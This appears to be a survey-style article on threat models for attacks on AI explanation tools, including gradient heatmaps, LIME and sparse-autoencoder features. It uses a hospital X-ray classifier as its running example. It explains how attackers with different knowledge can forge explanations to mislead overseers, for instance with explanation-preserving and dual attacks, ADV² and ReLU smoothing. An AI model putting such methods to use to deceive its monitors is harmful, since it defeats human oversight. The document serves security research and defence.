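# White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers of interpretability tools

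## Explanations, overseers and what a threat model states

Interpretability tools are procedures for explaining what an AI model is doing. Modern neural networks have so many learned parameters that even their developers cannot follow a decision from start to finish. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have therefore built many tools that condense a decision into something a person can understand, such as a coloured overlay on an image, a ranking of features or a list of concepts. Developers use these explanations to debug models, and people who depend on a model's output use them to judge whether it is based on sensible reasons.

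An attacker can interfere with that judgement by making the explanation misleading. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows. In the security literature, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, a grey-box attacker knows only parts of it, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Using these terms precisely requires first defining what the system consists of and what matters about an attacker besides knowledge.

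### From input to overseer

A hospital might use an image classifier to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia. The classifier is the model, the X-ray is its input, and the model returns a verdict. A separate program, the explainer, takes the model and the same X-ray and returns an explanation, here a heatmap colouring the areas that counted most towards the verdict. A doctor, the overseer, looks at the X-ray, the verdict and the heatmap together. The doctor has a reason to accept a verdict of "pneumonia" if the colour lies over a cloudy patch of lung, and to discount it if the colour lies over a label in the corner of the film.

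In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants received a map of this kind with radiographs of the upper limb so that they could check whether the AI's output related to the appropriate area. This check is useful because models do pick up shortcuts. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, skin markings, pen annotations and scanner artefacts among the features that heatmaps highlight. These correlate with disease in the training images but have no bearing on it.

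An explainer is vulnerable because it sits outside the model. In *SoK*, a systematization of research on attacks against explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) observe that an explanation added after the fact can diverge from the model's actual computation, and that an attacker may use this gap to make the explanation inconsistent with the prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that picks out every image region that substantially influences the output and no other region. A reader cannot tell by looking at an explanation map whether it meets that standard, because some explainers produce much the same map whatever the model's parameters are, and that map can still look convincing.

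Overseers can also disagree about what an explanation shows. When the radiologists in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* described the areas that an AI had marked on lung scans, they agreed on the main radiological label for only 12% of them. Heatmaps can still affect people's trust. In his doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) cites an experiment in which 410 participants picked mushrooms in a virtual forest with the help of an AI app. Those who also got heatmaps had better calibrated trust in the app. Noppel concludes that an explanation that an attacker can forge may leave a system more vulnerable than no explanation at all, because operators accept whatever looks good.

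### Three kinds of explanation

Heatmaps belong to the family of attribution maps, which give each input feature or pixel a relevance score. One way to compute the scores is from gradients. A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly, and for the X-ray the question is how far the pneumonia score would move if a given pixel became a touch brighter. With $\ell_c(x)$ as the model's score for the predicted class $c$ on image $x$, the simplest gradient map gives pixel $i$ the relevance

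$$r_i = \left| \frac{\partial \ell_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

In deep networks these values are noisy and scattered, and they measure sensitivity to a tiny change, which is not quite the same as relevance. Later methods were designed to reduce these problems. SmoothGrad averages the maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. GradCAM uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. It weights the activation maps of a late layer by gradients, adds them together, and scales the sum up to the size of the image. The result is a coarse, smooth blob that a doctor can read more easily than a scatter of dots.

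Another way to get an attribution map is to hide parts of the input and watch how the score changes. If the pneumonia score collapses when a grey patch covers the lower left lung, that region mattered. LIME, one of the most cited explainers, divides the image into segments, greys out random selections of them, records the model's score each time (about 2,000 times by default), and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model become the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals. However, Noppel explains that the scores are unreliable because an X-ray full of grey patches looks like nothing in the training data.

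The third kind comes from work on language models and looks nothing like a heatmap. Suppose the hospital also has a language model that drafts the written report. At each word the model computes an activation vector $h$, thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites $h$ as a longer vector $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from $f$. In the standard form, training minimises

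$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second keeps the number of active entries low. People, or another language model, then look at the texts on which an entry is active and give it a label such as "lung infection" or "uncertainty". The overseer gets a short list of labelled features that were active while the model wrote a sentence. The list therefore depends on the language model's activations, on the SAE and on whether the labels are right.

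### Goal, capability, knowledge

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by goals, capabilities and knowledge, and adds the stage of learning at which the attack takes place. Noppel and Wressnegger put the three parts into a single expression:

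$$\min_{A(K)} \; \mathrm{obj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \omega_N$$

The attacker's goal is obj. $A(K)$ is what attacker $A$ can produce from knowledge $K$, and each $\omega$ is a limit on what the attacker may do, such as a cap on how far an altered X-ray may differ from the original. $K$ can include some of the original inputs, the model's architecture and weights, and the explainer with its settings. The formal system ends at the explanation, so it leaves out what the doctor sees on the screen and what the doctor regards as suspicious, which an attacker may or may not know.

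The parts of a threat model, such as what an attacker knows and what they can change, vary independently. A technician who can alter X-rays before they reach the classifier may have a full copy of the model, because the hospital uses a public one, or may know nothing about it. Someone else may have the same copy but no way to alter the hospital's images. An attacker can also change an input without knowing what it is. Noppel gives the example of tampered hardware, where a sensor adds a pattern to images that the attacker never sees.

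The three parts of a threat model are related in practice. NIST lists the ability to send queries as a capability, although queries give an attacker knowledge, and anyone who can rewrite a whole system will usually know a lot about it. But a paper that states only one of the three does not fully describe its attacker.

### What the attacker wants

An insider at a clinic might want insurers to pay for unnecessary treatment. The insider could alter X-rays of healthy lungs, too slightly for the eye to notice, so that the classifier returns "pneumonia". *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reports that such changes can arbitrarily manipulate diagnoses from eye, chest X-ray and skin images.

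The heatmap may reveal the insider's attack, though. The attacks on a pathology classifier in *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021) targeted only the prediction, but they also clearly changed the heatmaps. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) shows the same for a melanoma image. An attacker who has to get past a doctor therefore has a motive to change the prediction while keeping the heatmap the same, which Noppel and Wressnegger call an *explanation-preserving* attack.

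An insider does not always need extra work to keep the heatmap unchanged while attacking the prediction. In *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), the maps for skin and eye images stayed the same under ordinary attacks on the prediction. A chest X-ray model without attention (a component that weights some parts of the image above others) sometimes produced a very different map, but only when the attack succeeded. So whether a heatmap alone would expose the insider depends on the model and the type of image.

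Noppel argues that the attacker should imitate the explanation map that an honestly trained model would produce, including its flaws. A map that perfectly matched an expert's annotation could arouse suspicion.

A *prediction-preserving* attack changes the explanation map without changing the model's prediction. For example, a classifier may correctly detect pneumonia while the altered map highlights the letter that marks the left side of the film, so the doctor reasonably rejects the result. A vendor could also use such an attack to hide a flaw, by making the map highlight the lungs when the classifier relies on pen marks. Fairwashing, which means presenting explanations that make an unfair model look fair, also belongs to this class. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) identifies a prediction-preserving attack as the first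 published attack on explanation methods. In that attack, Ghorbani and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the gradient map but kept the predicted class.

The remaining class is the *dual* attack, which changes both the prediction and the explanation. The insider at the clinic might well prefer it. If an attack only flips the diagnosis from "healthy" to "pneumonia", the old heatmap still explains why the lungs looked healthy and may not fit the new diagnosis. A dual attack also changes the heatmap, so that it highlights a believable patch of lung in support of the false diagnosis.

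Preserving both the prediction and the explanation is not an attack. Noppel's thesis adds an *explanation-only* goal for attackers who do not care what happens to the prediction.

Attacks differ in how they change the explanation, which matters as much as whether they change it. An *untargeted* attack pushes the map as far as possible from the unmanipulated one, and a doctor may well notice if the result makes no sense. A *targeted* attack steers the map towards a chosen one. Researchers who want that target to be plausible can use the unmanipulated explanation of another real image. *Semi-targeted* attacks fall in between, because the desired map depends on the input. If the attacker has to place a visible patch on the X-ray, for example, the aim might be to suppress the colour on the patch and leave the rest of the map unchanged. The scheme was designed for heatmaps, but it needs only a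 measure of how far two explanations differ, which also exists for two lists of SAE features.

### What the attacker can change

Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish attacks that manipulate the input, the model or the whole system. Of the 31 entries in their table of published attacks, 16 manipulate only the input, six only the model, five both, and four the whole system.

Input attackers usually work under a limit such as $d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon$, where $d$ measures the difference between the original X-ray $x$ and the altered one $\tilde{x}$. The limit is meant to keep the change invisible, which seems achievable for X-rays. In the observer studies in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024), experts identified the altered chest radiographs with less than 44.8% correctness. Tighter limits may let the attacker change only one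 corner of the image, or require a single alteration that works on every patient.

An attacker who manipulates the model changes its weights or replaces it, and the manipulated model must then pass the hospital's acceptance tests. One requirement is that its accuracy on test data be at most $\epsilon$ below an honest model's. A stricter requirement is that the two models give the same answer on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, including those the honest model gets wrong. Agreement matters most when the manipulated model replaces one already in use, since staff may notice if the answers for familiar cases change.

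An attacker who controls the whole system can show the original model's predictions alongside heatmaps from another model. The predictions are then unchanged, but the doctor studies an explanation of a different model. In his thesis, Noppel counts the training data as a fourth point of manipulation, separate from the model. He also warns against ranking the points by strength, because someone who controls the finished system can overwrite its outputs but cannot change training data held elsewhere.

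### Two meanings of "white-box"

The literature uses "white-box" and "black-box" for explainers as well as for attackers. In Noppel and Wressnegger's definitions, a white-box explanation method takes the model's parameters as an argument, while a black-box method uses only the model's outputs. Gradient maps and SAE features are white-box, and LIME is black-box. For attackers, the same terms describe what the attacker knows. Noppel's thesis uses them in both senses, a few pages apart. "Internals-based" and "query-based" are safer names for the explainers because they reserve "white-box" and "black-box" for attackers.

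What the explainer reads does not determine what the attacker knows, so all four pairings are possible. At the hospital they look like this:

| | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Internals-based explainer** (gradient heatmap) | A former employee of the vendor has the weights and the heatmap code | An outsider with an upload account gets back a verdict and a gradient heatmap |
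| **Query-based explainer** (LIME heatmap) | The same employee knows the weights and how LIME greys out segments | The same outsider gets back a verdict and a LIME heatmap |

The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues belongs in the top left because it needs the gradient of the explanation, which requires access to the model. Baniecki and Biecek report that later methods manipulate explanations without access to the model, which puts the attacker in the right-hand column. The attack by Slack and colleagues belongs in the bottom left. Their system ran one model on real inputs and another on LIME's artificial queries. The people who built the system knew all of it, while LIME had access only to its outputs.

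A phrase like "an attack on black-box explanations" therefore does not specify what the attacker knows. Noppel and Wressnegger's table lists the type of explainer attacked in each of its 31 entries, ten of which involve a query-based explainer. It has no column for what the attacker had to know.

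## What the attacker knows: defining the three settings

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" come from research on attacks against predictions, in which the attacker only wants the model to make a wrong prediction. The definitions need some adjustment to fit attacks on heatmaps.

### Full knowledge and no knowledge

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, all its parameter values and its training data. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy (March 2025) lists the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), and also covers attackers who know about any defences. NIST acknowledges that these are very strong assumptions, which researchers make to test a system in the worst case. Some real attackers may come close to having this much knowledge,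 and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) gives the example of an insider.

The definitions disagree about training data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, use "white-box" for access to the model's parameters and record the data separately. NIST counts an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as grey-box. This matters little for a gradient heatmap, which depends only on the trained model and the X-ray. Knowing the explainer matters much more. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, write an explanation as

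$$e(x) = \phi(f_D, x; R)$$

where $f_D$ is the model trained on data $D$, $\phi$ is the explainer, $x$ is the input and $R$ is anything else the explainer uses, such as a reference dataset. A white-box attacker on explanations therefore has the model's weights, the explainer's code and settings, and $R$. This attacker can work out the heatmap for any altered X-ray before the doctor sees it, apart from the random draws in methods such as SmoothGrad and LIME.

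A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can only use its interface, which *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* compares to an oracle in cryptography. The interface returns a label or a list of probabilities for each input. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023) separates attackers who see the probabilities from those who see only the decision. If the insider at the clinic sees probabilities, they can notice the pneumonia score rise from 20% to 23% after a small change and continue in that direction, but if they see only labels, they can't detect progress until the label changes. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

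Researchers also use "black-box" for attackers who know quite a lot. *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) compares two "black-box" attackers from earlier papers. One knew all the features the classifier computed from its inputs, while the other had only the raw data.

### Rival meanings of "grey-box"

NIST and *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) use "grey-box" for the whole range between white-box and black-box. Other papers use it for one particular attacker, but they differ on which one.

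Some researchers define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the network but not its defence. In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) put an autoencoder in front of an image classifier. It rebuilds each image with only the structure the classifier needs, to remove the attacker's changes. Their grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not this mechanism. In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) rebuild the image from the classifier's intermediate features and reject the input if the copy is poor. Their grey-box attacker knows the unprotected classifier but is unaware that any defence exists. Liu and colleagues treat this attacker as the main threat because confidentiality and product packaging make it hard to learn everything about a real system.

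*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a scheme by Carlini and Wagner in which the same attacker, who has the classifier's parameters but knows nothing about the detector, is instead called a "zero-knowledge adversary".

Kotyan's grey-box attacker knows only the model's architecture, the parameters of some layers, or both. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), the attacker knows how the developers configured and trained the model but not its parameter values. The grey-box attacker in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) doesn't know the weights either. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* gives part of the training data as its example of grey-box knowledge. DAFAR's grey-box attacker has the entire classifier, and so knows far more about the model than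 any of these.

"Grey-box" can also describe the attacker's method. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) equates grey-box attacks with transfer, in which the attacker prepares an image that fools one model and uses it against another. But the paper's black-box attacker also uses transfer, by training a substitute model, preparing images against it and using them on the real one. The same attack therefore fits both definitions.

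*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses the term "grey-box" most loosely. It describes grey-box text attacks as those made with "limited to no knowledge" of the model. It then discusses an earlier paper with "grey-box" in its title, whose method needs the target model's architecture and weights during training.

How much less effective an attack becomes depends on which information the attacker lacks and on the attacker's goal. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested a grey-box attacker who lacked a regression model's training data and its prior, the assumptions made about the parameters before seeing any data. The attacker instead used other data from the same source and a different prior. When the goal was to shift the model's average prediction, weak attacks worked about as well as they did with full knowledge, but stronger ones did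 much worse. When the goal was to change the whole predicted distribution, grey-box attacks failed at every strength. An attacker who lacks the prior and one who lacks knowledge of the defence may get very different results, even though both count as grey-box.

### Ordering what an attacker knows

Several researchers have replaced the three labels with a list. Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model, to which NIST refers readers for grey-box attacks, has four dimensions: the features the attacker can read, the learning algorithm, the training instances, and leverage, which means the features the attacker can change. Their example is a commercial malware detector with a public architecture, private training data and a mixture of known and secret features. It is neither white-box nor black-box, and a defender could not tell from the label "grey-box" alone which parts are secret. Because leverage is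 a capability, FAIL describes more than the attacker's knowledge.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework covers knowledge alone and gives it a mathematical order. They represent each source of information as an *information extraction oracle*, a formal device that the attacker can query. One oracle ranks above another if the attacker can efficiently compute the lower one's answer from the higher one's. Someone with the weights can compute the model's scores, and someone with the scores can read off the winning label. With $O_M$, $O_S$ and $O_L$ for the oracles that return parameters, scores and labels, this gives

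$$O_L \sqsubset O_S \sqsubset O_M$$

Some pairs of attackers cannot be ranked by what they know. One attacker may know which architecture a hospital uses, while another knows the score for a given X-ray, and neither fact reveals the other. An attacker can also know both. A single scale from black to white cannot represent this because it ranks every pair of attackers.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort the information into four categories:

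- Model information includes the parameters, the exact architecture or a list of possible architectures, and the scores or labels that come back from queries.
- Data may be the training data, other data from the same distribution, or unrelated data.
- Training information may be the complete training procedure or a single fact about it, such as the loss function.
- Defence information may be the algorithm with its parameters, the algorithm alone, or a list of candidates.

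They applied these categories to the paper behind projected gradient descent, a standard attack that alters an image in many small steps. All three of that paper's "black-box" attackers had the training data and the original training procedure, and two also had the exact architecture.

The three settings are ranked by how much the attacker knows, but an attacker who knows more does not always succeed more often. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey, an attack that used only the predicted labels fooled undefended image classifiers 99.49% of the time, about as often as attacks that used the weights. They also found that none of the 83 recent papers they had gathered gave the attacker any information about a defence. Research on image attacks has thus mostly dealt with the attacker's knowledge of the model alone.

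### A grid for the model and the explainer

An attack on explanations involves both the model and the explainer, because together they produce the heatmap. A former employee of the vendor may have all the model's weights but not know whether the hospital uses a plain gradient map, SmoothGrad or GradCAM. A change to the X-ray that leaves one of these maps intact could visibly alter another.

Carlini and Wagner's scheme involves both a classifier and a detector, as does DAFAR. Liu and colleagues stress that an engineer can attach or remove their defence without affecting the classifier. The hospital can do the same with an explainer that it adds after training. An attacker's knowledge of the classifier can therefore vary separately from their knowledge of the detector or explainer.

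Full knowledge of the model means knowing its architecture and all its weights. Partial knowledge means knowing some of these, or having information that helps the attacker build a similar model, such as the training data. If the model is hidden, the attacker has at most its answers to queries. Full knowledge of the explainer means knowing the method, its settings and any extra resources, such as the weights and labels of an SAE. Partial knowledge may be the name of the method without its settings, or a short list of likely methods. If the explainer is hidden, the attacker does not know which method the hospital uses, and may not know that it uses one at all.

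| | **Known explainer** | **Partly known explainer** | **Hidden explainer** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known model** | White-box | Grey-box: known model, partly known explainer | Grey-box: known model, hidden explainer |
| **Partly known model** | Grey-box: partly known model, known explainer | Grey-box: both partly known | Grey-box: partly known model, hidden explainer |
| **Hidden model** | Grey-box: hidden model, known explainer | Grey-box: hidden model, partly known explainer | Black-box |

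A colour name alone fully describes only two of the nine cells. An attacker can also move easily from one cell to another. An outsider with an upload account starts in the black-box cell, but moves one column to the left if the caption under the heatmap reads "GradCAM".

How much an attacker can do in a given cell also depends on the type of explainer. In the "hidden model, known explainer" cell, an outsider is much better placed against LIME than against a gradient map. LIME is query-based, so an outsider who knows its settings and can send enough queries can run it and get roughly the same map as the doctor. An outsider who knows all the code for a gradient map but sees only the model's scores would have to estimate the gradient from many queries.

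### Knowing the internals and seeing the output

The grid does not cover what the system returns. Oksuz and colleagues deal with this in their review of 25 studies in which attackers use explanations to steal information. The target may be the model itself (*model extraction*), the fact that a certain record was in the training data (*membership inference*), or the contents of a private record (*model inversion*). "Black-box", they point out, may describe a service that returns only a label as well as one that returns the full gradient. They therefore describe an attack setting by six items:

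$$\mathcal{T} = \langle G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q \rangle$$

$G$ is the attacker's goal and the asset at risk. $K_M$ is the attacker's knowledge of the model, and $O$ is the prediction output, such as a label or a score. $A_E$ is how the attacker acquires explanations. $K_D$ is auxiliary data and knowledge, such as a collection of similar X-rays. $Q$ is the query budget and whether the attacker can adapt each query to earlier answers.

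The tuple keeps $K_M$ apart from $O$ and $A_E$ because knowing a model's internals is different from seeing what its interface returns. Oksuz and colleagues illustrate this with work by Milli and colleagues, whose attacker does not know the parameters but can ask for the gradient at any input. If the model is linear, with $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, then

$$\nabla_x f(x) = w$$

so a single answer contains all the weights. Neural networks take more queries, but the gradients still help a great deal. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the attacker built a copy with 95% accuracy from 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Calling this attacker black-box understates what the interface gives away, while "white-box" wrongly implies access to the parameters.

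An attacker does not always need the interface to supply the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways of getting one, which at the hospital might look like this:

- The service sends a heatmap back to the person who uploaded the X-ray.
- The attacker makes a heatmap independently, from the model's predictions or from a surrogate.
- Someone leaks or shares a heatmap that the hospital made for another patient.
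- A developer has privileged access to quantities that the service never shows to users.
- The hospital publishes a simple model that approximates the classifier's overall behaviour.

Removing heatmaps from the upload service would stop only the first of these. The leaked heatmap also shows why Oksuz and colleagues want a threat model to name three roles: the caller who sends the query, the person whose data it concerns, and the adversary. At a hospital, these could be a technician, a patient and someone who intercepts the report.

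The tuple was designed for attacks on privacy and on the confidentiality of models, and the review excludes attacks that merely manipulate an explanation. In the attacks that it covers, the explanation is a source of information. An attacker who wants to mislead a doctor has to change the explanation, and for that it helps to know how the explainer works. The tuple has no separate entry for this. Adding $K_E$ for knowledge of the explainer, and $K_H$ for knowledge of the human overseer, gives a version that suits attacks on explanations:

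$$\mathcal{T}' = \langle G, K_M, K_E, K_H, O, A_E, K_D, Q \rangle$$

The rows of the grid correspond to $K_M$ and its columns to $K_E$.

### What the attacker sees and what the overseer expects

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box don't specify whether the attacker sees the explanation. A technician who alters X-rays before they reach the classifier may never see the heatmap shown to the doctor. This hardly matters if the technician knows both the model and the explainer, because they can compute the heatmap themselves. Seeing the heatmap is more useful to an attacker who knows less. An outsider who gets a heatmap back with each upload can change the image, check the result and try again, without knowing how the explainer works.

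Some systems show explanations only for certain outcomes. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), a user receives an explanation only when the model's prediction is positive. An attacker can still collect these explanations, count how often each feature appears, and use them as part of a surrogate. A threat model should therefore state whose explanations the attacker sees and for which outcomes.

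Researchers can measure how much this access is worth. Oksuz and colleagues propose comparing an attacker who has the explanation with the same attacker without it:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

$M$ measures the success of attacker $A$, $o$ is the prediction output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is auxiliary knowledge and $Q$ is the query budget. This was intended for privacy attacks, but it would work equally well if $M$ measured how often an altered heatmap misled a doctor. Everything except the explanation has to stay the same, but the paper notes that many studies also change the attack method.

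The colour names also omit what the attacker knows about the overseer's expectations. Baniecki and Biecek describe the main goal of an attack on explanations as deceiving the recipient, and recipients differ in what they find suspicious. An attacker might know which part of the lung a radiologist expects to see highlighted, how the hospital's heatmaps normally look, or whether staff compare two kinds of heatmap. Knowing the weights doesn't provide any of this information, and a radiologist at another hospital could have much of it without knowing anything about the model.

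In their framework, Fenaux and Kerschbaum represent whatever screens the inputs, such as a human reviewer, as a *distinguisher* $D$ that outputs 0 for a normal input and 1 for a suspicious one. The attacker has a version of it, $D'$, which may be inaccurate. The attacker produces candidates until one passes $D'$ and then submits it, and the attack fails if the real $D$ flags that candidate. Fenaux and Kerschbaum assume by default that $D' = D$, so the attacker knows exactly what will pass.

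Their distinguisher judges only the input, but a doctor also judges the heatmap. For an attack on explanations, $D$ would have to cover both, and assuming $D' = D$ would mean the attacker can predict the doctor's reaction to any heatmap. A white-box attacker may be unable to do that, so the heatmap could match the attacker's target exactly and still look wrong to the doctor.

### Four hard cases

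Suppose a service keeps its model's weights secret but returns a plain, signed gradient map for each X-ray. If its documentation names the method and settings, the attacker belongs in the "hidden model, known explainer" cell, and $A_E$ records that the service supplies the explanations. But if the model is linear, a single query makes the attacker white-box, because the gradient reveals the weights and the score then gives the constant $b$. A threat model for such a service should therefore state the attacker's initial knowledge and the query budget.

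Now suppose the hospital uses a public classifier but keeps its explainer secret. On a scale that considers only the model, anyone who downloads the classifier is a white-box attacker. The grid puts this person in the "known model, hidden explainer" cell, the counterpart of the grey-box attacker in DAFAR. If the attacker sees some of the hospital's heatmaps together with the X-rays, they could run several common explainers on the same X-rays and compare the results with the hospital's heatmaps, which might narrow the explainer down to one or two candidates.

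*AUTOLYCUS* (2023), a study of model extraction, gives its attacker "black-box access" to the model. But the attacker also knows the model's type, such as a decision tree, and the type and range of each input feature, has at least one sample to start from, and receives an explanation with every label. *AUTOLYCUS* argues that an expert could infer the model's type anyway, but the model is still partly known. The explanations come from LIME or from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. If the attacker knows which method the service uses but not the method's settings, the explanation method is partly known too.

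The last case is an attacker who trains a copy of the model. In the paper on projected gradient descent, an attacker with the architecture, training data and training procedure is black-box. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* describes a grey-box attacker who knows the training details and configuration and trains a replica on the same or similar data. Under the grid, both have partial knowledge of the model, because neither has the actual weights. The grid classifies their knowledge of the explainer separately. If the hospital announces that it uses LIME with particular settings, this attacker moves to the "partly known model, known explainer" cell and can run the hospital's explainer on the replica. The resulting heatmaps may still differ from the hospital's, because two networks trained the same way can end up with different weights.

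## White-box attackers: full knowledge of model and explainer

An attacker who has the hospital's actual weights and explainer can preview the doctor's heatmap without relying on a replica. They can also use the weights to calculate derivatives, because a neural network is one long formula. These derivatives show how a slight change to any pixel would change both the pneumonia score and the heatmap.

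### A map that flips while the score barely moves

A model with only two inputs is enough to show how a score and its explanation can come apart. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a patch of lung, let $x_2$ be the brightness of the letter in the corner of the film, and let the score be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(300\,x_2)$$

The lung patch determines nearly all of the score. The letter adds a ripple that never exceeds 0.01 in either direction. A gradient map gives the two inputs the relevances

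$$\left( \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\right|, \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right| \right) = \left( 1, \; |3\cos(300\,x_2)| \right)$$

Suppose that $x_1 = 1$ and the attacker moves $x_2$ from $\pi/600$ to $\pi/300$, a shift of about 0.005.

| | Before: $x_2 = \pi/600$ | After: $x_2 = \pi/300$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score $f$ | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Gradient map | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Top-ranked input | Lung patch | Letter |

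The score falls by about 1%, which would change the diagnosis only in a borderline case. The map used to give all the relevance to the lung and now gives the letter three times as much as the lung. Both maps show the gradient correctly. At the second point the score is three times as sensitive to the letter as to the lung, but only for tiny changes, because the ripple soon reverses. A doctor who reads the map as showing what mattered for the diagnosis will draw the wrong conclusion.

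An attacker who has the formula can find this shift without trial and error. At the starting point, the slope of the score in $x_2$ is $3\cos(\pi/2) = 0$, so a small move barely changes the score. But the slope changes at a rate of $-900\sin(\pi/2) = -900$, so the same move changes the gradient map sharply. In general, a ripple of height $a$ and frequency $\omega$ adds at most $a$ to the score, $a\omega$ to the gradient and $a\omega^2$ to the rate at which the gradient changes. Here those numbers are 0.01, 3 and 900, which shows how a ripple too small to affect any prediction can dominate a gradient map.

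### The ADV² objective

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, combined the two calculations in an attack they called ADV², which they published in its final form in 2020. Their white-box attacker picks a wrong class $c_t$ and a target map $m_t$, and looks for an altered image $x$ close to the original $x_\circ$ that produces both:

$$\min_x \; \underbrace{\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x), c_t)}_{\text{needs the model}} + \lambda \underbrace{\ell_{\mathrm{int}}(g(x; f), m_t)}_{\text{needs the explainer and the model}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(x, x_\circ) \le \epsilon$$

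The prediction loss $\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model $f$ assigns to the wrong class, so it falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. The explanation loss $\ell_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the squared difference between the target map and the map that the explainer $g$ produces for the altered image. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the explanation loss relative to the prediction loss. The attacker needs only the original image to enforce the limit on $\Delta$, the largest change to any pixel.

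How much the attacker must know about the explainer depends on its type. Zhang and colleagues attacked one example of each of four types:

- GRAD is the plain gradient map. Its formula is public, so everything else the attacker needs is in the model's weights.
- CAM adds up the activation maps of the model's last convolutional layer, weighted by the connections from that layer to the predicted class. These numbers also come from the model.
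- RTS is a second neural network that learns to draw the map in a single pass. After training it no longer consults the classifier, so the attacker needs this network's own weights.
- MASK replaces parts of the image with noise and searches for the smallest part that the prediction depends on. The attacker has to know the settings of this search in order to predict where it will end.

The second term therefore requires little knowledge beyond the model for GRAD and CAM, but much more for RTS and MASK. A former employee who had only the classifier's weights would be a white-box attacker against a hospital that uses a standard gradient map. The same person would be a grey-box attacker, who knows the model but only part of the explainer, against a hospital that had trained its own RTS network.

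### Why ReLU networks hide the direction of attack

The gradient map posed a problem for ADV² because pushing the map towards a target requires the map's derivative. The map is already a derivative of the score, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which are zero in many image classifiers.

The cause is the ReLU, a function inside the network that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLUs divide the space of possible images into a great many regions, and within each region the raw score is a linear function of the pixels. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, the prediction is piecewise linear and the gradient map is piecewise constant. Anywhere inside a region the map stays exactly the same, so the calculation tells the attacker that no direction is better than any other. (The last step of a classifier, which converts raw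 scores into probabilities, adds some curvature of its own.)

In the two-input example, this would be like redrawing the ripple as a chain of short straight lines. The slope is constant along each line and jumps at each corner. An attacker in the middle of a line gets no hint about where the nearest corner is, but crossing one still changes the map abruptly while the score hardly moves. The attack is therefore harder to find, but the map is no more stable.

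Attackers get around this by rounding off the corners. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), the attacker works on a copy of the network with every ReLU replaced by the softplus function

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

For large $\beta$ this is almost identical to a ReLU, but its second derivative is not zero, so an attacker can use the copy to find which way the map will change. The finished image was then tested on the original ReLU network. Zhang and colleagues used a different smooth curve for the same purpose. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes replacing the ReLUs in this way as a common technique. An attacker needs all of the weights of the hospital's network to make a smoothed copy of it.

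CAM has no such problem. Its map for class $c$ at position $(i, j)$ is

$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j]$$

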